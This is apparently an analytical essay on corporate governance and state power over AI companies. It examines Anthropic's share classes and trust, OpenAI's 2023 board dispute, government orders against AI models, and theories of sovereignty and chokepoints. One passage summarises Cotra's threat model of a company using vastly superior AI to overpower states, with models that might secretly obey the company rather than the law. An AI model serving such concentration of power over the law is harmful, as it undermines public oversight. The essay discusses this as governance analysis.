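OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft since 2023. In February 2026 Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $110 billion, and in April Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company. Two of the new investors also supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI therefore has more suppliers to choose from, but it still depends on them for both funding and hardware.

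Attorneys general have less power over Anthropic, which was never a charity. It is a public benefit corporation, and under Delaware law mainly shareholders can sue such a company's directors for ignoring its public purpose. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, once the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore allowed many more people to sue, though Delaware courts give directors wide latitude.

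### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic describes its structure as "novel" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The main novelty is that different kinds of share carry different powers.

| Holder | Share class | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
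| The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | F (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other three directors |
| The public and other ordinary shareholders | A | The remaining 49.9% on general matters |
| Mostly suppliers, such as Amazon and Google | N | None, except where the law requires them |
| Employees other than the founders | E | Certain limited matters only |

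The trust has up to five members, none of whom has a financial interest in Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four members and one empty seat. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads the think tank CNAS, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

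Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Before choosing a trustee, they must notify a committee of Anthropic's board. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?* A founder therefore learns who the next trustee may be, but the notice requirement does not give her a veto.

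The founders' voting share is new. Before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* revealed that Anthropic had asked shareholders to approve it. The founders could not have kept control through ordinary shares. By Lichtenberg's figures, each of the seven owns about 240 million shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote.

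If most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shares. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. An outside shareholder who won every vote would therefore need several years to replace all the directors the trust does not choose.

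### How to change the trust

The trust's share has no expiry date, so anyone who wants to end its power has to change the rules. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the charter in force before the listing allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder.

Anthropic said in 2023 that, because the trust was an experiment, sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change it or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. The company first published the trust agreement in October 2026, when it filed it alongside the S-1.

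Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the trust's independence depends on disagreement among the people it is supposed to oversee. A reasonable argument for this override is that the four trustees could also go badly wrong, and they choose their own successors and nobody else can vote them out.

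### Two hypothetical disputes

Suppose the trust's four directors want to hold back a new model that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wants to release. The other three directors side with him. The board votes four to three against release, and the same majority can dismiss him if he releases it anyway. The founders cannot replace the four directors, because their 50.1% does not count in those elections.

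Legally, the trust would win a dispute with the founders. But the founders could ask the employees to help them change the trust, or threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them. They would probably get their way if most employees backed them, as most of OpenAI's employees backed Altman. If many employees instead shared the directors' worry about the model, the trust would have a good chance.

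The four-to-three vote also depends on a full board. When loops wrote on 7 October, the trust had not filled one of its four seats, which had been empty since May. That left three directors on each side, so Amodei, as chief executive, could have won this dispute with his casting vote unless he had a conflict of interest. According to a chart in Zinner's article, one of the trust's four seats also needs an additional approval, which could slow the trust down again.

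For the second dispute, suppose the founders want to merge Anthropic into a larger company and the trust's four directors object. Under Delaware law, the board generally has to approve a merger before the shareholders vote on it, so the directors can stop it. If the directors wanted the merger instead, they could get it through the board, but the founders could vote it down. If the founders split with no majority, the ordinary shareholders would decide.

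### Information, staff and money

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the trust has formal authority over who sits on the board, but Anthropic's managers have most of the information. The trust can block major decisions, as described in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), but only indirectly. The trustees advise and choose directors, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy.

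Under the pre-listing charter, Anthropic had to notify the trustees before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. To use that notice, the trustees need to understand it. Anthropic describes them as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the current four made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The safety committee of Anthropic's board consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, while a computer scientist leads OpenAI's equivalent. The outside assessors who now work inside both companies could help the directors if their findings reach the board unfiltered.

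Employees are as important at Anthropic as they were at OpenAI in 2023, because any rival would hire them. Anthropic's employees also have a formal vote, which OpenAI's did not. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that employees lose this voting stock if they join a competitor. The stock has no financial value, so the prospect of losing it is a weak reason to stay. If five of the founders left in protest at the trust, the founders' special vote would end after 90 days, which would strengthen the trust's legal position even though the company had lost most of its founders.

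Money is less of a weakness for Anthropic now than it was for OpenAI. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, so no single investor could quickly cut off its funding. But Zinner puts its commitments, nearly all for computing, at about $900 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after 30 September. The $117 billion would cover about 20 months at that rate, not counting salaries and other costs. If the trust's directors paused sales of Anthropic's best models for a year, they would soon have to explain how the company would pay for its computers.

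Most of the companies that supply those computers hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Amazon owned 14.6% after the listing and Google 13.4%. Their contracts give suppliers other kinds of influence. According to Rijo, Google can make up to $30 billion of funding conditional on revenue targets. Broadcom, which lends Anthropic money to rent its equipment, can charge 13% interest instead of 9% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of its terms. Under such contracts, a long pause for safety could cost Anthropic money even if no supplier asked it to change course. Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

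### Which powers anyone has used

| Power | Holder | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss OpenAI's chief executive | The charity's board | Used on 17 November 2023, reversed four days later |
| Oppose OpenAI's restructuring in court | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Not used, but they won conditions in 2025 |
| Halt the release of an OpenAI model | The Foundation's safety committee | No public case of it overruling managers |
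| Elect Anthropic's directors | The trust | Used several times, most recently known for Narasimhan in April 2026 |
| Remove one of those directors | The trust | No public case |
| Cast 50.1% of the general vote | Anthropic's founders | Available only since the listing in November 2026 |
| Overrule the trust | Founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the filing | No public case |

A power can influence people without being used, as the attorneys general showed. Anthropic's managers may already avoid plans that the trust's directors would reject, without outsiders knowing. Or the directors may nearly always agree with the managers. Either could explain the lack of open conflict. OpenAI's board also looked powerful before it tried to use its authority.

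A government in a hurry will deal with a firm's managers. Anthropic's trustees, whose main power is to elect directors, could have done little in June, when the company shut down two models within hours of the Commerce Department's letter. They could matter more in a long dispute. For example, if a government wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and the founders were ready to agree, the trust could elect directors who would refuse, unless the founders and employees combined to overrule it.

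## What the cases show about rival accounts of who governs

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive, but they lost the resulting dispute in four days. The table compares their case with seven others.

| Case | Who held legal authority | Who could run or stop the technology | Who could inspect it | Who prevailed, and how quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's chips for Huawei, 2020 | Taiwan, over the factories; the United States, on a disputed claim, over chips made with its technology | TSMC; the United States could cut off its machines and parts | TSMC, though it did not always know the final buyer | The United States; shipments ended within four months |
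| Nexperia, 2025 | The Netherlands, over the parent company; China, over the plants in China | The head office in Europe; managers who sided with Wingtech in China | Each side, in its own plants | Each side kept its own plants; China restricted exports within four days, and the Dutch order lasted 50 |
| The International Criminal Court prosecutor's email, 2025 | The Netherlands, as the court's host; the United States, over Microsoft | Microsoft and the court's administrators | The court, Microsoft, and American investigators with a warrant | The United States, within about three months |
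| Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 | Ukraine, over its territory; the United States, over SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX, at once |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The Pentagon, over its operations and purchases; Anthropic, over what it agreed to sell | The Pentagon and its contractors, once they had a copy | The Pentagon, its own use of Claude; Anthropic, the training | Nobody after nine months; Anthropic kept its limits, and one of two designations stands |
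| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | The Commerce Department, on disputed grounds | Anthropic and its cloud partners | Anthropic and the testers it let in | The Commerce Department, within hours; it lifted the controls after 18 days |
| DeepSeek's R1 model, 2025 | Each government, on its own territory | Anyone with a copy and enough compute | Anyone, the weights; nobody, all the uses | Italy acted against DeepSeek's own service within two weeks; nobody recalled the weights |
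| OpenAI's board, 2023 | The board | Managers and staff, on Microsoft's machines | Managers and staff, who decided much of what the board heard | Altman and the staff, in four days |

The European Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they had no outcome by early December 2026.

The American government won three of these disputes, and each time it wanted something to stop. Parties that wanted a technology to keep running, or to work differently, did worse. Ukraine wanted wider coverage, the Pentagon wanted Claude without two restrictions, the Dutch government wanted Nexperia's chips to keep flowing, and OpenAI's board wanted the company to carry on under someone else. A company can obey an order to stop by switching something off or turning away a customer, but the other demands required skilled people to keep cooperating.

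### States still govern

Krasner (2001), in the magazine essay *Sovereignty*, argued that states had never had as much control as was supposed by people who thought television, the internet and free-moving capital were killing the state. The printing press spread Martin Luther's ideas across Europe within a decade, and some of the monarchs who could not contain them lost their lands or their heads. Powerful companies were not new either. In the 18th century the East India Company's political power and military force rivalled those of many governments.

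Krasner argues that states survive while what they try to control changes. From the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, European rulers began to give up control over religion because religion had proved too explosive, and their authority over other matters became more secure. In the 20th century governments took up monetary policy, and some later gave it up, as Ecuador did when it adopted the US dollar in 2000. Meanwhile, taxes and public spending in the richest countries have grown as a share of national income since the 1950s. A government that leaves the design of AI models to companies may therefore be making a kind of choice that governments have made before. But Krasner's argument is mainly about whether states survive, and a state can survive without any say over AI.

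According to a review by Movius (2007), the lawyers Goldsmith and Wu argue in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that governments keep control of a technology that crosses borders by coercing local intermediaries. A government that cannot reach a foreign website can still give orders to the internet providers, banks and subsidiaries on its own soil. In another review, also titled *Who Controls the Internet?*, Salons reports their view that forecasts about globalisation mostly leave out government coercion, and that this is their most important omission.

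One of their examples closely resembles the Fable 5 order. The Hoover Institution recounts that in 2000 a French court told Yahoo to keep French users away from Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Yahoo objected that it could not tell which users were French. Experts advising the court estimated that it could identify about 70% of them from their internet addresses, and perhaps 90% if it also asked users to declare their nationality. In January 2001 Yahoo banned most such items for everyone, though it denied that the ruling was the reason. Anthropic also withdrew a service worldwide after a government told it to separate one group of users from the rest.

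The Fable 5 order supports this account best, since the Commerce Department had to coerce only a single domestic company. DeepSeek's R1 fits it worst. Italy could act against the company's own service, but a person running a private copy needs no intermediary that a government can easily find. Goldsmith and Wu would probably reply that a law can work without stopping everyone, since banks and hospitals obey bans and most people avoid a model that is inconvenient to use. This reply works for most laws, but it is weak when a model's danger comes from a few determined users.

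Another difficulty is that "states" covers very different governments. Ukraine could not make SpaceX do anything in 2022, and the Netherlands could not restore one email account in The Hague. This fits Krasner's view that only a few states, above all the United States, had enjoyed autonomy, control and recognition for most of their history. His account then comes close to the claim that the United States still governs, along with China and sometimes the European Union.

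### Technology companies as powers in their own right

In 2021 Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that the world had reached a "technopolar moment". In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he summarised the idea as a few very large companies taking control over societies, economies and even national security away from states. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, which disagrees with him, quotes his concession that these companies "face constraints on their power to act".

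In 2021, Bremmer sketched three possible futures: companies might free themselves from national borders, governments might reassert control in a technological cold war, or technology firms might replace states as the leading powers. In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) concluded that none had come about. China's government had taken full control of its technology companies. In the United States, companies increasingly shaped government policy and had the state's backing abroad, so foreign governments hesitated to regulate them for fear of retaliation from Washington.

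Bremmer argues that AI and space technology need government support in a way that earlier internet platforms did not, so an alliance with Washington became more valuable and some executives tried to capture the government instead of escaping it. His main example was Elon Musk, who had spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 elections and was then running a drive to cut the federal government. Bremmer warned that the partnership might fray. Musk left the government about two weeks after the article appeared, and within days he was feuding publicly with Trump, who threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies.

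The companies' resources give the argument some weight. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal compares the $3.3 billion that the US government put into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024. He adds that the leading laboratories understand their models better than regulators do and could cut off a weaker state's access to computing or models in a dispute over tax or content rules.

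Bremmer opens with his strongest case, Starlink in Ukraine. He says that Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea even after the Pentagon interceded for Ukraine. But the Pentagon was only making a request, and Musk says he never received a presidential order. If so, he had real power over Ukraine, but he had power over the United States only because the president did not use his own power.

The Fable 5 shutdown fits worst with Bremmer's older claim that companies rival states. GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, his summary of his 2025 article, says of AI companies that "no government has the ability to move fast enough to rein them in". In June 2026 one government did so in an evening. Bremmer could reply that the government acted on a finding by Amazon, another technology giant, and settled with Anthropic within three weeks. That would support his newer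 claim that corporate and state power are merging, but it does little to support the older one.

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026), who forecasts AI progress, makes a different argument, about a company that does not yet exist. Cotra notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, but that this gap would mean a much bigger difference in ability if AI greatly sped up AI research. For example, if research ran ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The leader's AI might then be so far ahead that nobody else's could defend against it. Police and armies would have to buy their protection from that company, and could not be sure whom its models obeyed. Or the company could keep its best model to itself and use it to design weapons.

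Cotra suggests requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, and to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with safeguards against anyone secretly training them otherwise. An outside party would have to check compliance with both requirements. She would also like several companies to remain about equally advanced, but recognizes that a close race leaves less time for safety work.

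The order against Anthropic came a week after Cotra's essay. It is weak evidence against her argument, because she is describing companies with far more capable models. It also shows a conflict between her first rule and export controls. For two weeks no customer could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, while the order left Anthropic's American staff free to do so. If a government stops the sale of a dangerous model and does nothing else, it creates the internal-only model that Cotra fears. One reader replied that governments would more likely nationalise the companies, at least in part. They could do so only if officials noticed the lead in time, and officials rely heavily on the companies to tell them.

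### Whoever holds the chokepoint

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) trace power to the structure of economic networks. They argue that global networks tend to develop hubs because newcomers connect to members that are already well connected. In the simplest model, a member's chance of attracting the next link is proportional to the number it already has, so a member with 30 links is 30 times as likely to get it as a member with one. Economies of scale and learning by doing also tend to create hubs, and they probably better explain why TSMC and ASML became so central.

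Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and governments later find uses for them. Farrell and Newman call this "weaponized interdependence". A state can collect the information that passes through a hub, which they call the panopticon effect, or it can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their theory sets three conditions:

- The network has one or a few hubs that others cannot easily avoid.
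- The state has physical or legal jurisdiction over them.
- Its laws and agencies allow it to use them.

They test this on two networks, SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT, based in Belgium, carries the messages through which banks arrange international payments. The United States and its European allies could use it both to gather information and to exclude a country's banks, provided they agreed. On the internet, American agencies collected enormous amounts of data, but the government had no institutions for making online companies cut off other countries. Market size and military strength were much the same in both cases, so they cannot explain why the United States could exclude countries from one network but not the other.

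The restriction on TSMC's sales to Huawei meets all the conditions. Every advanced factory needed American machines, the machines' makers were under American jurisdiction, and the Commerce Department had a licensing system ready. The Fable 5 order extended that system to an online service, which is roughly what Farrell and Newman, writing in 2019, thought the United States could not do. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) calls this a threshold, because earlier controls had covered chips, capital and model weights but not access to named models already on sale. It predicts that different countries will end up with different versions of American AI. The extension may not last if a court decides that using a hosted model is not an export.

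Starlink fits Farrell and Newman's theory least well, because the company used the hub and the state with jurisdiction over it did not. Farrell and Newman write about states and treat companies mostly as the means by which states act. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) offers a reply by defining the idea in terms of any "actor" that exploits its position in a network. That definition covers Musk, but it makes the theory less precise, because it doesn't explain whether a company or its government will decide when both can use the same hub.

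Farrell and Newman say that their theory does not apply where supply has no single point of control, such as in the oil market. Published weights, like those of DeepSeek's R1, are an even clearer example, so R1 is not a counterexample to the theory, although it looks like one.

The theory also predicts that using a chokepoint weakens it, because targets can adapt by withdrawing from the network, building substitutes or finding chokepoints of their own. After the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, China's government began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. In 2025 Farrell wrote in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in Programmable Mutter, that the United States was no longer the only country with chokepoints. China had used its hold on rare earths, the metals in many magnets and electronics, and Washington had scaled back its own threats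 in response. Nexperia's Chinese plants are a smaller example of a Chinese chokepoint.

How quickly targets adapt depends on what they have to replace. Nexperia found other places to package its chips in about a year, whereas China still cannot match ASML's EUV machines. Frontier models are closer to the Nexperia case, because open models trail closed ones by months. Access to a particular American model is therefore a much less durable chokepoint than access to the EUV machines used to make the chips it runs on.

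Farrell and Newman thought the greatest risk to American power was that allies would build alternatives, since allies are the most able to do so. The June order gave allies a reason to try. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some foreign governments now doubted whether they could depend on American AI, and quoted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, on the danger of "overreliance on certain models". Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) points out that the same administration was trying to persuade other countries to buy American AI. CEPA adds that the shutdown hurt people defending computer systems while Chinese competitors gained ground. But an ally that doubts American AI still has to buy from an American company if it wants the best model.

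### Authority that is shared or in the wrong place

Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, reject the idea that companies are replacing states. They distinguish sovereignty as an institution from sovereignty as a practice. As an institution, sovereignty is open only to states. Big technology companies are richer than most states, but none can join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty. In practice, states have long governed with private help. Contractors fight in wars, and during the pandemic health ministries traced infections through Apple's and Google's phone software. On this view, a state that works through companies is not necessarily less sovereign, because sovereign power now includes private sources.

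They therefore expect governments to seek control over AI companies and to govern through those companies at the same time. The European Union has regulated American technology companies while working with them on its "sovereign cloud". Ukraine's list of approved Starlink terminals, which SpaceX enforces, is a good example from after their essay.

Chesterman is less comfortable with the arrangement. In a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, he writes that states' authority "no longer maps neatly onto the sources of power that matter most". His example is the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, governments commit to making their digital laws comply with international law but only "call on" companies to respect it. He also objects to the word "we" in writing about AI governance, because the states and companies that could act have different powers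 and may not want the same things.

The dispute over Claude at the Pentagon fits this account best. The Pentagon had authority over military operations, but Anthropic controlled how it trained the next model. Fried argues that the two sides were really fighting over who could "define, interpret, and enforce those terms over time", and after nine months neither had won.

TSMC's sales to Huawei fit Chesterman's account worst. The United States changed one rule, and TSMC, across the Pacific, gave up one of its two largest customers. Chesterman accepts that chip controls show how much power some states have, but replies that this power is contingent, because the Biden administration's controls on model weights did not survive the change of president. That shows that American policy is unstable, but it does not show that the United States lacks the power to carry it out.

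A bigger problem with the idea of shared authority is that it fits almost any outcome. A company's obedience can be taken to show that the state needed its cooperation, and its refusal to show that power lies elsewhere. Farrell and Newman's account is easier to test because its conditions let an outsider guess beforehand who will prevail. Srivastava and Bullock's description is probably the most accurate of the four over several years, but it would have been little help in predicting what Anthropic would do on the evening of 12 June.

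### Does legal authority have force of its own?

Companies' readiness to obey doubtful orders is one reason to think that legal authority is just a name for whatever a powerful party can enforce. TSMC followed an American rule whose legality lawyers dispute, because it could not risk losing its machines. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 when the government only asked it to. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation in March but obeyed the Commerce Department's letter three months later. Disobeying the letter carried criminal penalties, while refusing the Pentagon's contract terms had never been a crime.

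But those threats depended on law too. The United States could cut TSMC off from machines only because American toolmakers would obey an American export ban. The penalties in the Commerce Department's letter frightened Anthropic because a court that upheld the order would probably have enforced them. In both cases, disputed authority over one party relied on settled authority over another. Orders failed where that settled authority was missing. Dutch judges, for example, could not punish a manager in Dongguan, and the Chinese authorities would not do it for them.

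Courts provide better evidence that law has its own force, because they sometimes rule against the stronger party. When a San Francisco judge with no troops and almost no budget suspended President Trump's order against Anthropic in March 2026, civilian agencies could use Claude again. A reviewer of Goldsmith and Wu's *Who Controls the Internet?*, in a review with the same title, complains that they treat the rule of law and government power as one thing, so that they "really cannot lose". In Anthropic's case the two conflicted, and the court's ruling prevailed for civilian agencies. The state attorneys general also got concessions from OpenAI in 2025 without suing, which they could hardly have done if nobody had expected courts to listen to them.

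Access to courts is uneven. Anthropic could invoke the First Amendment, and one of its American customers sued over the Fable 5 order. The British government lobbied the White House instead, and Ukraine had nowhere to appeal against Musk. Even those who can sue may find that a dispute is over before a judge rules, so law protects a company best against its own government and in disputes that last for months.

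Recognition by other states made little difference to who could run or stop anything in these cases. Taiwan enforces its export controls even though few states recognise it. Ukraine was widely recognised when it could not get coverage for its drones. According to Krasner, recognition gives a state guaranteed access to international organisations and sometimes to finance. It also lets a government make treaties that others can rely on later. Wingtech can take the Netherlands to arbitration only because the Chinese and Dutch governments signed an investment treaty. No technology company can create such a right for its customers.

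### What eight disputes cannot show

All eight cases were included because they involved a disagreement, so they provide almost no evidence of how often legal authority and effective control coincide. If governments gave companies a thousand instructions about chips and AI in these years, a collection of disputes would look the same whether companies obeyed 990 of them without complaint or only half.

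Quiet compliance is also hard to interpret. A company may obey because it accepts the government's right to decide, because it is afraid, or because officials asked only for what it was going to do anyway. When the United States left the licensing of some ASML machines to the Dutch government, the Dutch held both authority and control on paper, but American pressure had helped to bring about that arrangement.

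The sample is lopsided in other ways. The American government or an American company plays a leading part in at least six of the eight cases, and Anthropic is in two of them. The same bureau of the Commerce Department issued the orders that stopped TSMC's sales and Fable 5, so the two successes are not really independent. The sample also leaves out disputes that the parties settled in private. Farrell and Newman chose their two networks partly because their theory predicted different results in each, which is a fairer test than picking out conflicts.

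A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. The Fable 5 order shows that a government can outpace an AI company, and Starlink shows that a recognised state can lack control over a service its army needs. Finding out which is more typical would require examining a full set of decisions, such as every Dutch ruling on an ASML licence or every private letter in which the Commerce Department told a company that it needed a licence, but most of those records are confidential.
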